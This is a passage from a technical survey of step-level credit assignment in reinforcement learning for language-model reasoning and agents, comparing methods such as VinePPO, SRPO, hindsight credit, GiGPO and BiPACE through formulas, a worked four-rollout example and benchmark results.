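Here ηₖ is the k-th continuation, and the actual reward replaces V̂(sₜ₊₁) at the end of the rollout. K is 9 by default. All tokens in a reasoning step share one advantage. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the gradient comes from the original rollouts.

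These estimates are unbiased for any K, but noisy. In the four rollouts, a sound setup has a true advantage of 1/6. With nine continuations from the prompt and nine from m, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23, which is larger than the advantage. GRPO's credit for the same step is either +1/2 or −1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.47, so VinePPO roughly halves the noise. VinePPO also gives C's setup the same credit on average as A's and B's, whatever happens later in C.

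Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only the value estimates and kept the settings they had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment fairly well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 23.0% with VinePPO, 18.1% with PPO and 17.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.0%, 42.8% and 36.4%, respectively. On grade-school problems, VinePPO's lead over PPO was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The smaller model's MATH accuracy rose with the number of continuations per state, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

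Each VinePPO training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still reached PPO's best MATH accuracy 3.0 times as fast overall with the smaller model and 1.5 times as fast with the larger, because it needed far fewer updates.

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and estimated the value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, PPO's critic picked the best step only slightly more often than chance would. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which may only reflect an ability to distinguish hard problems from easy ones. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, whereas the errors of the Monte Carlo estimates shrank as the outcome became more certain.

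Most reasoning steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. VinePPO therefore does much of its sampling at steps that deserve almost no credit, which takes a lot of compute when rollouts are long. With 8 rollouts, 20 states in each and 9 continuations per state, it needs 8 × 20 × 9 = 1,440 continuations. If the states are evenly spaced, an average continuation is about half as long as a full rollout, so the continuations contain about 90 times as much text as the original rollouts. With 9 continuations per turn, 8 software-repair rollouts of 64 turns each would need 4,608 continuations, each with its own tool calls.

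### Choosing where to reset

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, return to just one state per prompt and train on the new continuations themselves. The model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts. The method takes the first failed rollout, keeps its text up to some thought, and samples a group of new endings from there. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses that thought at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model to find the first incorrect thought in its own attempt and resets to just before it.

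Each prompt has four ordinary rollouts and four new endings. Both groups use GRPO's advantage, each with its own average and standard deviation. For the new endings, the update includes only the tokens after the reset, not the text they share. All tokens within an ending still get the same advantage.

Suppose C is the seed and the model correctly finds the arithmetic slip. SRPO then resets to m, and the average reward of the new endings estimates V(m) rather than V(x). With enough endings, and without dividing by the standard deviation, correct algebra gets +1/3 and a slip gets −2/3, which are the true advantages. SRPO discards the seed, so C's sound setup isn't penalised. If D is the seed, the error is in the first thought, so SRPO resets to the prompt and the new endings form an ordinary GRPO group.

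Samanta and colleagues say they discard the seed, which is the first failed rollout, so that the ordinary group remains an independent sample. But removing that failure leaves too many successes in the group. If the model succeeds half the time, the first rollout left in the group succeeds 75% of the time.

The theoretical argument for SRPO concerns improvable states, in which some action has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the probability that a state the policy visits is improvable. Samanta and colleagues compare random resets with resets guided by an oracle that recognises improvable states. The guaranteed gain in expected reward from one update is

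random resets: τ²p² / (8H·Rₘₐₓ),

oracle resets: τ²p / (16H·Rₘₐₓ),

where H is the number of steps and Rₘₐₓ is the maximum reward per step. The number of samples required also falls by a factor of p². If one state in ten is improvable, the oracle cuts the samples by a factor of 100 and raises the guaranteed gain fivefold.

The result assumes that the oracle makes no mistakes, that a finite set of candidate functions contains the true action values, and that other states offer almost no room for improvement. It covers a single update of an older algorithm, Conservative Policy Iteration, which mixes the old policy with a greedy one. The required number of samples grows with the number of possible actions, which is enormous when an action is a whole thought. The theorem therefore explains why the choice of state matters, but it can't predict how much SRPO will gain.

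In the experiments, random resets did about as well as GRPO. SRPO did best on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six of ten with OLMo-3-7B. All the training problems came from a collection of olympiad mathematics. On held-out problems from that collection, SRPO scored 25.5% with Qwen, compared with 25.0% for GRPO and 26.0% for the untrained model. The larger gains were on other subjects, and some varied widely between runs. On physics, for example, SRPO scored 45.5% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, and GRPO scored 26.9% with a standard deviation of 6.8. Such gains are hard to attribute to better credit assignment on olympiad problems.

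The coding result is clearer. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO, while RRPO again performed about the same as GRPO. Training and evaluation used the same 383 problems with different unit tests, so the result shows faster learning on those problems rather than generalisation to new ones.

Samanta and colleagues also compared the resets in the coding experiment with error locations chosen by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of SRPO's resets came at or before the error, leaving a clean prefix. At least one of the four new endings succeeded for 28.7% of clean prefixes and 16.3% of prefixes that contained the error. Finding the error helps, but the model still failed all four times from most clean prefixes.

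### What a reset can restore

A text-only state is a sequence of tokens, so a program can restore it exactly by copying the sequence. The model's internal calculations are slightly less reproducible because rounding errors depend on the order of arithmetic operations. That order changes with how the software batches requests and whether it processes the text all at once or token by token.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects credit estimates. At tokens where the model's top two choices were close, he compared the average reward after the chosen token with the average after the runner-up, using four continuations for each. He did this once from the model's original internal state, saved in memory, and once after feeding the text back in. The two estimates disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases where at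 least one estimate was non-zero. Repeating the run from the original state gave disagreement in 15.1% of cases. Most of these disagreements were between zero and a non-zero value, and only 3.9% of the estimates made from re-fed text had the opposite sign.

The errors averaged about zero, so they should do little harm to methods like VinePPO that average over many steps. They matter more when a researcher uses a few estimates to identify the "critical" tokens of a rollout. The differences disappeared when Matteson used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batching.

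Restoring a live tool environment is much harder, because its state exists outside the transcript. If an agent has edited a file, feeding the transcript back to the model doesn't undo the edit. A snapshot of the agent's machine can restore the file, but it can't restore a remote database or recall a sent email. Zhang adds that web pages change, services time out or limit requests, and users don't answer the same way twice. Even where snapshots work, the system has to store one for every state it might return to and run the tools again for every continuation.

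### The hindsight ratio

Hindsight credit assignment avoids reruns by using the outcomes that rollouts have already produced. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the probability h(a | s, z) that the policy took action a in state s, given that outcome z followed. Bayes' rule gives

h(a | s, z) / π(a | s) = P(z | s, a) / P(z | s).

A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference. With a pass/fail reward and success as the outcome, the two probabilities on the right are Q(s, a) and V(s), so

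A(s, a) = V(s) · [ h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) − 1 ].

In the example, the policy chooses a sound setup three quarters of the time, but every successful rollout has one. The ratio is therefore 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, and the advantage is 1/2 × (4/3 − 1) = 1/6, as before.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that assigns credit from each rollout's own return. With a single final reward, an action gets

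(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, R)) · R.

The setups in A and B each get +1/4 and C's gets 0, which again averages to 1/6. C's sound setup is no longer penalised for the later slip. But D's faulty setup also gets 0, although its true advantage is −1/2. The derivation doesn't hold here because it requires every action to have some chance of producing every possible return, and the faulty setup never succeeds. If it succeeded once in a hundred attempts, the average would be right, but all the negative credit would come from the one success, which would get about −49.

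Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model to estimate h. This is difficult for language agents, whose actions can be any text, so recent methods estimate the ratio in other ways.

### Hindsight for language agents

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the agent's own model to judge its actions. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. This step generates no new text, so it takes only 8.3% of training time. HCAPO weights the rollout's reward by a ratio calculated from these probabilities, normalises the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In successful rollouts, it sets negative hindsight corrections to zero.

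HCAPO's weak point is the denominator. The formula divides by the action's probability before the outcome is known, but HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score of all actions in the rollout. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the outcome is known, while a clever one rises from 0.05 to 0.4 once it is known. The true ratios are 1 and 8. If the rollout's average hindsight score is 0.6, HCAPO gives them 1.5 and 0.67, which favours the routine action. Tan and colleagues justify the substitution by noting that an action's ordinary probability is the average of its hindsight probabilities over possible outcomes. This doesn't justify HCAPO's average, which is taken over different actions in different states.

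*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects this by scoring each action with and without the outcome. It divides the ratio of the two scores by its average over the rollout, weights the reward by the result, and compares actions taken from matching observations. On the shopping site WebShop, weighting by the hindsight score alone gave a success rate of 75.8%, and the full method gave 79.4%. This 3.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the full method's standard deviation of 2.7 points.

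Even with the correct formula, the estimate of h may be poor, because the probability a model gives an action when told the outcome may differ from how often that action occurs in successful rollouts. In a WebShop run, actions scored 0.92 on average during the first 50 training steps without the outcome and 0.28 with it. True hindsight probabilities should, on average, raise the log-probability of the actions taken, so the large drop suggests that the score partly reflects the unfamiliar prompt. Dividing by the rollout's average corrects for this drop only if it affects all actions equally. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measuring relevance rather than causal contribution.

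Another limitation of HCAPO and RELACE is that both multiply the hindsight weight by the reward. When the reward is zero, the product is zero for every action, so the weights can't distinguish C's sound setup from its arithmetic slip.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) avoids estimating h. If an action always leads to the same next state s′, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the hindsight ratio for success is V(s′)/V(s). GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the action's credit. Hindsight credit is then a comparison of state values, so it adds no information to accurate values.

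To estimate those values, GraphHCA combines all the rollouts of a task into a graph and merges identical environment states. It sets the value of success to 1 and failure to 0, then works backwards, giving each state 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. This took 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.06% of the total time. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, averaging over observed continuations gave a success rate of 95.7%, compared with 90.1% when using only the best continuation.

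GraphHCA requires rollouts to reach identical states. A, B and C reach m with different texts, so it wouldn't merge them, and C's setup would get a value of zero because its only continuation failed. Merging can also hide relevant differences, since two agents may be in the same room with different histories or different numbers of steps left. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines such cases.

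The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken from identical observations.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO | ALFWorld: method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: GiGPO | WebShop: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
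| RELACE | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

GRPO's ALFWorld score differs by almost ten points between papers, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. All three methods clearly beat GRPO, but HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between HCAPO's runs. Final success rates also don't show whether a method gave credit to the right actions. Testing that would require comparing the method's credits with Monte Carlo values.

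### Credit as a causal effect

Zhang defines credit by comparing an action with a reference action. This comparison describes a causal effect, and he sets out when resampling can measure it. Both actions must start from the same restored state, including any hidden part that affects the result, and both must be possible there. The continuations must follow the same policy, with the same time limit, scoring and treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions. VinePPO and the reset methods can meet these requirements for text-only problems, apart from the small numerical differences that Matteson measured.

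Logged rollouts may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a simple example, which can be illustrated with a software agent. Suppose half of all machines have configuration 0 and half have configuration 1, but the transcript never mentions the configuration. The agent always takes action 0 on machines with configuration 0 and action 1 on machines with configuration 1, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly these logs.

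| | Action 0 works on | Action 1 works on | Average effect of choosing 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | configuration 0 only | both configurations | +1/2 |
| World 2 | both configurations | configuration 1 only | −1/2 |

More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent never tries the other action on either machine. The transcripts can't give a language model the answer either, because they are identical in both worlds. Zhang therefore treats a language model's hindsight scores as the model's predictions, unless researchers check them against real reruns. Only 10 of the 42 credit-assignment papers he audited proposed mechanisms that explicitly addressed missing information about the environment.

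The example depends on the hidden configuration influencing the agent's choice. If the log contains everything the model saw, and the model samples its action from the probabilities it computed, nothing else about the machine can affect that choice, so comparing the outcomes of different actions in the same context is valid. A long context almost never occurs twice, though, so there is usually nothing to compare. Merging similar contexts makes comparisons possible, but any detail lost in merging may have influenced both the action and its result.

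## When two states can share a value estimate

Once two rollouts differ by one token, they never share a state again, because every later state contains all the earlier text. A and B both reach the sound setup m, but in different states. Resampling avoids this by producing several continuations of one state. Comparing existing rollouts requires a rule for which different states to treat as equal.

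Two agent rollouts can occasionally reach exactly the same state, because many agent frameworks rebuild the prompt at every turn from the task, the current observation and the last few turns.

### Four kinds of equality

Text equality means that the model has the same tokens in its context. Two such states have the same value by definition.

Observation equality means that the environment's latest message is the same in both states, even if their histories differ. Suppose two shopping agents see the same product page, but only one has selected the required size, and the page doesn't show the selection. Clicking "buy now" succeeds only for that agent, so the two states have different values.

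Value equality means that V(s) = V(s′) under the current policy, which is enough for two states to share a baseline. The setups of A, B and C have equal values by assumption, although A's equations and C's sentences have few words in common. Two states with equal values may still require different actions. A method also can't group states by value directly, because it is still trying to estimate those values.

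Two states are behaviourally equal, or bisimilar, if every possible action has the same consequences from both. Two search pages that differ only in a timestamp are bisimilar. They can still have different values, because the policy's choice of action depends on the text. If irrelevant text on one page makes the model click the wrong link more often, that page has a lower value even though the links on both pages work the same way.

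### Matching observations

GiGPO uses observation equality. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, collect all the steps in a group of rollouts that start from an identical observation. Each action's step-level credit is

Aˢ(aₜ) = (Rₜ − mean(Rₜ)) / F,

where Rₜ is the final reward, discounted by the number of turns still to come, and the mean covers every action taken from that observation. F is either the standard deviation or 1. GiGPO adds this credit to GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

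In one WebShop example, an agent clicks the second item on a search page, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another rollout, the agent clicks "next page" and eventually fails. All three clicks start from the same page, so GiGPO compares them and ranks the first item highest, the second item next and "next page" last. The discount separates the two item clicks, which would otherwise tie because they belong to the same successful rollout.

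With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and F = 1, GiGPO succeeded on 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and on 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8%. The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

Exact matching fails when only one step starts from a given observation. The mean is then that step's own return, so its credit is Rₜ − Rₜ = 0 however good or bad the action was. This is the extreme case of the (n − 1)/n shrinkage that also affects GRPO. A state group keeps 7/8 of the gradient with eight members, 1/2 with two and none with one. Because state groups vary in size, a higher learning rate can't make up for this, and rarely visited states get too little weight.

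Singleton steps still receive GRPO's advantage, and if no observation ever repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. In ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues found that singletons made up less than 35% of state groups throughout training. In *BIPACE*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 34% to 21% in their own GiGPO run. Early in training, more than a fifth of state groups had at least ten members, even with only eight rollouts per task, because untrained agents kept returning to the same places. A written solution has no observations to match, so GiGPO can't be applied to the four rollouts.

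### Adding history and consequences

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds history to the matching rule. Its method, HGPO, builds nested groups of steps. The broadest group contains all steps with the same current observation, the next contains those whose previous observation also matches, and so on up to K past observations. HGPO calculates an advantage within each group and averages them with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so groups that match more history count more. With K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

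As matching gets stricter, the number of steps that can be compared drops quickly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the table shows the percentage of steps with at least one match.

| Past observations that must match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 90 |
| 1 | 77 | 59 |
| 2 | 54 | 40 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 |
| 4 | 19 | 9 |

When He and colleagues trained only on steps whose full history matched, training failed. On WebShop, HGPO with K = 4 reached 78.1%, compared with 73.2% for GiGPO with the same amount of history in its prompt. The lead shrank to 1.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The history in the prompt mattered at least as much as the grouping, since showing the smaller model four past turns instead of two raised GiGPO's score by 6.7 points.

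Mixing histories biases the estimated advantage of an individual step, and He et al. describe it as a source of bias. But if the members of a state group come from different rollouts and F = 1, mixing mainly adds noise to the gradient. Their average is then a baseline that depends only on what came before the action (apart from the harmless shrinkage), so the expected gradient keeps its direction. Repeat visits within one rollout do bias the gradient, because the return from the first visit depends on the action taken at the second.

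The theoretical analysis of HGPO's noise is too optimistic. It adds the variances of the nested estimates as if their errors were independent, but the state groups overlap, and all of them contain the step being evaluated.

Matching history also leaves many steps without credit. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports that 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps got no signal from comparison with their peers, either because they were alone in their state group or because every member of the group had the same return. The paper's method, ProGPO, therefore adds a second kind of credit, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the estimated value after a step minus the value before it. It raised success on WebShop from 67.6% to 71.5%.

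ProGPO estimates these values by averaging over several depths of history, weighting each depth by n/(σ² + ε), where n is the number of returns, σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant. This can go wrong with pass/fail rewards. If a state has an even chance of success, three rollouts from it will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time. Ignoring the discount, their returns then have zero variance, so the formula gives a poor estimate a very large weight.

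*SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) tests whether identical observations come from the same underlying situation. It starts from GiGPO's state groups and separates two states if they allow different actions, or if the same action produces a different reward or leads to a different next state. It then rechecks the states that led to them, so the distinction spreads backwards through the rollouts. States reached by the same actions from the same start get extra weight in each other's averages.

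In one WebShop group, seven of eight rollouts succeeded. The other began with the same two actions as the rest but took an invalid third one. It then reached the same pages, clicked "buy now" and failed. GiGPO penalised every action in that rollout, including the two that all eight shared. SHADOW separated the final states because the same click produced different rewards, then worked back to the third action and put the main blame on it.

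On ALFWorld with the smaller model, SHADOW reached 96.1%, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. Without the separation step it reached 89.8%, so separation accounts for most of the gain. But if two states allow the same actions, SHADOW can separate them only by comparing what the same action did in each, and exact repeats are rare when an action is a paragraph of reasoning. It also relies on the environment being deterministic, since a tool that fails at random would make equal states look different. And because it uses what happened after a state to choose that state's baseline, the usual proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged doesn't apply.

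### Facts and numbers as states

Search agents seldom see the same text twice, because slightly different queries return different pages. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state by the facts it has found. For each question, it lists the facts needed to derive the answer. If the question is where a film's director was born, the agent needs to find out who directed the film and where that person was born. After each turn, a separate language model checks which facts the agent's findings now establish. Two steps belong to the same state group if the same facts were established before each step began.

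They tested this rule on 55,571 steps from 5,922 rollouts. When they grouped steps by the similarity of the retrieved text, 79.4% of the state groups contained only one step, compared with 19.0% when they grouped by facts. Steps with similar text could also differ in how many facts the agent had established. In one pair, the retrieved text had a similarity of 0.987, but one agent had established none of the 12 required facts and the other had established eight.

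KnowGPO also changes the reward. A step's credit depends on how many new facts it establishes compared with other steps in its state group. The next table shows the separate effect of each change on average accuracy over four test sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% |
| Grouping by facts, credit from the final reward | 37.4% |
| Credit for new facts, no grouping by facts | 38.4% |
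| Both (KnowGPO) | 40.8% |

Better state groups alone added almost nothing when the credit still came from the final reward. Even the larger differences are uncertain, because two runs with the same formula scored six points apart on one test set. KnowGPO's formula is the same as GRPO's when the weight of the step-level credit is zero, but the KnowGPO run with that setting scored 28.0% and the GRPO run scored 34.0%.

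KnowGPO needs a reference answer and at least one successful rollout to build its list of facts, and it works only where a list of facts captures progress. Two agents with the same facts can also be in states with different values, for example if one has nearly run out of turns.

For mathematics, Chen and colleagues, who built the SVEB benchmark, propose a rule called Numca, which represents a state by the numbers that have appeared so far. It estimates the value of each set of numbers by averaging the rewards of all rollouts that reached it. On SVEB problems with many intermediate numbers, its error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group average. On science questions, which contain few useful numbers, it did no better than the group average (0.217, compared with 0.215). Training with Numca raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks to 55.5%, compared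 with 54.1% for GRPO.

The four rollouts show that grouping states by their numbers can be misleading. The setups of A, B and D all contain 3, 5, 12 and 46, so Numca would group them together even though D has swapped the prices. C's setup contains 36 and 2, so it would be left on its own. To separate D from A and B, Chen and colleagues' more general method, Hista, which compares hidden states, would have to detect a difference that isn't in the set of numbers.

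### Correct state groups in the example

Suppose a rule correctly puts the setups of A, B and C in one state group and D's in another. The average rewards are then

V̂(x) = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/2,

V̂(m) = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3,

V̂(n) = 0.

Two formulas turn these averages into credit. GiGPO's step-level formula takes the final reward and subtracts the average for the state in which the action was taken. ProGPO's second kind of credit is the change in estimated value from one state to the next, with the actual reward as the value at the end. The table compares them, leaving out discounts, division by the standard deviation and the GRPO advantage that GiGPO adds. The third column shows the result of each formula if the method matches only identical text, which makes every state after the prompt a singleton.

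| Rollout | Step | Identical text only | Reward minus state average | Change in estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | sound setup | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/6 |
| A and B | correct algebra | 0 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| C | sound setup | −1/2 | −1/2 | +1/6 |
| C | arithmetic slip | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| D | faulty setup | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| D | correct algebra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are the same as for a perfect critic with λ = 1 and λ = 0, and again only the change in value gives C credit for its sound setup. Each rollout's credits in the change-in-value column still add up to its GRPO advantage without division, so grouping only moves credit between steps. If only states with identical text are grouped, all of the credit goes to the first step, because the estimated value of a state alone in its group is already the final reward.

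A wrong rule for grouping states can reverse the credits. Numca's state groups would give D's faulty setup +1/6 and C's sound setup −1/2, when D's should get −1/2 and C's should get +1/6.

The estimates match the true values here only because the example's rewards happen to be typical. With three rollouts, the estimate at m has a standard error of √((2/3 × 1/3)/3), or about 0.27, which is larger than the 1/6 credit for a sound setup. If B had also made a slip, the estimate at m would have fallen to 1/3 and the estimate at the prompt to 1/4, halving the setup's credit to 1/12. D is the only rollout in its state, so D's second step gets zero credit whatever the step contains. Zero is correct in this example only because the model never recovers from n.

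### Bisimulation and MICo

Bisimulation offers a way to define equality without knowing the values in advance. Formally, two states x and y are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

r(x, a) = r(y, a) and P(C | x, a) = P(C | y, a).

Here r is the immediate reward and P(C | x, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to C. The bisimulation metric turns this condition into a distance:

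d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ W(Pₓₐ, Pᵧₐ) ].

W measures the distance between the two distributions of next states when the possible next states of x are paired with those of y to make that distance as small as possible. Two states are therefore close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close.

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) explain in *MICo* that the bisimulation distance between two states limits how much their values can differ under the best possible policy, but not under an arbitrary one. Wang and colleagues write that merging bisimilar states preserves value for every policy, but this is true only for policies that act the same way in both states.

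In the example, the program that scores a written solution checks only the final answer, so any given continuation earns the same reward after D's faulty setup as after A's sound one. "The answer is 5" is correct in both cases. Apart from length limits, m and n are therefore bisimilar, yet their values under the current policy are 2/3 and 0. D's setup is bad because of its effect on what the model writes next, which bisimulation ignores.

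MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", builds the policy into the distance:

U(x, y) = |rₓ − rᵧ| + γ E[ U(x′, y′) ].

Here rₓ and rᵧ are the expected immediate rewards under the current policy, and x′ and y′ are next states sampled independently by following that policy from x and y. Castro and colleagues prove that |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ U(x, y), so two states at a small MICo distance must have similar values under the current policy.

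With a single pass/fail reward, no discount and continuations of equal length, the MICo distance is simply the probability that one continuation succeeds and the other fails:

U(x, y) = V(x)(1 − V(y)) + V(y)(1 − V(x)).

The distance between m and n is 2/3, which equals the difference in their values. But the distance from m to itself is 4/9, because two continuations from the same state often end differently. Castro and colleagues acknowledge this property and call MICo a "diffuse metric".

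The non-zero self-distance weakens a guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive for state groups. If no two members are more than 2ε apart in MICo distance, and values change by at most L per unit of distance, a state's group average differs from its true value by at most 2Lε in expectation. But two states that both have a 50% chance of success are 1/2 apart even if they are identical. A small ε is therefore possible only when the outcome is almost certain, so the guarantee is weak for the uncertain states, where credit matters most.

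Castro and colleagues also train a network so that its vectors reflect MICo distances. The angle between two vectors corresponds to a reduced distance, from which they subtract half of each state's self-distance. Under the same pass/fail assumptions, this works out as

U(x, y) − ½U(x, x) − ½U(y, y) = (V(x) − V(y))².

A reduced distance of 0.01 therefore means a difference in value of 0.1. Castro and colleagues prove with a different example that the reduced distance can be smaller than the difference in value, but in randomly generated decision processes with rewards at every step, the reduced distance was larger on average. A language model's hidden states are not trained this way, so neither result shows how closely the angles between them track differences in value.

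### How coarse a state group should be

Larger state groups average over more rollouts, which reduces noise, but they are more likely to mix states with different values. Suppose a state with value 2/3 has three rollouts, and another state, whose value is lower by δ, has three more. The first state's own rollouts give an estimate with a mean squared error of (2/9)/3, or 0.074. Pooling all six cuts the variance to about 0.037 but shifts the average by δ/2, which adds δ²/4 to the error. Pooling therefore helps if δ is below about 0.38. With 30 rollouts from each state, it helps only if δ is below about 0.12. The best similarity threshold becomes stricter as the number of rollouts grows, so one tuned for small groups may be too loose for large ones.

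The harm from a wrong merger also depends on how the method uses the average. If a rule put m and n in the same state group, both would get an estimated value of 1/2. If credit is the change in estimated value, every setup would get zero, and training would no longer directly discourage D's swapped prices. If credit is the reward minus the state average, D's setup would still get −1/2, and the merger would only add noise to the credit for the second step.

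## Clustering agent steps by hidden state

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues replaced the matching rules of GiGPO and HGPO with a comparison of hidden states. Their method, BiPACE, has two parts. BiGPO groups the steps of one task's rollouts by the similarity of the model's hidden states. This similarity stands in for a bisimulation-style distance, which is impractical to compute for a language agent. PACE changes how credit is computed from each group's returns.

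### From prompts to clusters

After the rollouts finish, BiPACE runs the prompts from all turns through the model in an extra forward pass, and BiGPO takes the hidden state f(s) at the last token of each prompt. This hidden state comes from the eighth-to-last layer in the 7-billion-parameter model and the twelfth-to-last in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Because the prompt ends before the agent acts, f(s) contains no information about the chosen action or its outcome.

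BiGPO scales each vector to length 1, φ(s) = f(s)/‖f(s)‖, so that only its direction matters. It then uses the cosine distance

d(s, s′) = 1 − φ(s) · φ(s′),

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones.

BiGPO clusters the steps in a single pass. The first step starts a cluster. Each later step joins the cluster with the nearest centre if the distance is at most ε, and otherwise starts a new cluster. When a step joins, the centre moves to the running average of the cluster's members, rescaled to length 1. With the larger model, ε is 0.10, which allows an angle of about 26 degrees between a step and the centre. Steps from different tasks never share a cluster. If ε is zero and a hash of the observation replaces the hidden state, BiGPO reduces to GiGPO's exact matching.

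### Comparing actions within a cluster

GiGPO's step-level credit uses the step's own return, so it penalises a good action for a later blunder. PACE replaces that return with the average return of all steps in the cluster that took the same action:

Q̂(s, a) = average return of the steps in the cluster that took action a,

V̂(s) = average return of all steps in the cluster,

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s).

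Wang and colleagues call this the Q-style form. Two actions count as the same if their command text is identical, even if the reasoning before it differs. This makes sense in these environments because only the command affects what happens next.

A step alone in its cluster gets zero step-level credit, as in GiGPO. If the cluster has other steps but none with the same action, the step's credit is its return minus a leave-one-out baseline, which is the average return of the other steps. BiPACE then adds the step-level credit to the rollout's GRPO advantage.

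The four rollouts illustrate this if the agent writes its setup in one turn and submits an answer in the next. Suppose BiGPO correctly clusters A, B and C together after the setup and leaves D by itself. A and B submit 5, C submits 6, and D submits 7. The table leaves out discounts and the GRPO advantage.

| Rollout | Setup, if each wording is a separate action | Setup, if all sound wordings are one action | True advantage of setup | Answer | True advantage of answer |
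|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +2/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| C | −2/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If PACE treats the three sound setups as one action, C's setup gets the positive credit it deserves even though C failed, which GiGPO's step-level formula can't achieve. But exact text matching treats all four setups as different actions, so C's setup is penalised again. PACE is therefore better suited to short commands such as "open fridge 1" than to written reasoning.

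The fallback also gives rare actions slightly too much weight. In a cluster of n steps, it multiplies the credit of a unique action by n/(n − 1) but leaves the credit of repeated actions unchanged. In the table, this gives C's slip a credit of −1 instead of −2/3.

A second version of PACE, the diff-peer form, subtracts the average return of the steps that took a different action. On average this gives

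A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s)),

so an action that the policy chooses 80% of the time gets five times its true advantage. With three or more possible actions, these unequal factors can change the direction of the gradient. Wang and colleagues don't claim that either form leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Sharing returns also makes wrong clusters more harmful. The two shopping agents are on the same product page, but only one has selected the required size. Both click "buy now"; the agent with the required size gets a return of 1, and the other gets 0. GiGPO gives the clicks advantages of +1/2 and −1/2. If BiGPO puts the two steps in one cluster, its Q-style form averages their returns and gives both clicks an advantage of zero. The prompt includes recent history, so the hidden states may differ enough to put the steps in separate clusters, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

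### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft. TextCraft is a text game modelled on Minecraft in which the agent makes an item by following a chain of recipes. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations across runs.

| Benchmark | Model size | GiGPO | HGPO | BiPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 92.8 ± 1.1 | 93.5 ± 1.2 |
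| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 97.1 ± 0.9 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 71.5 ± 4.0 | 71.9 ± 2.1 |
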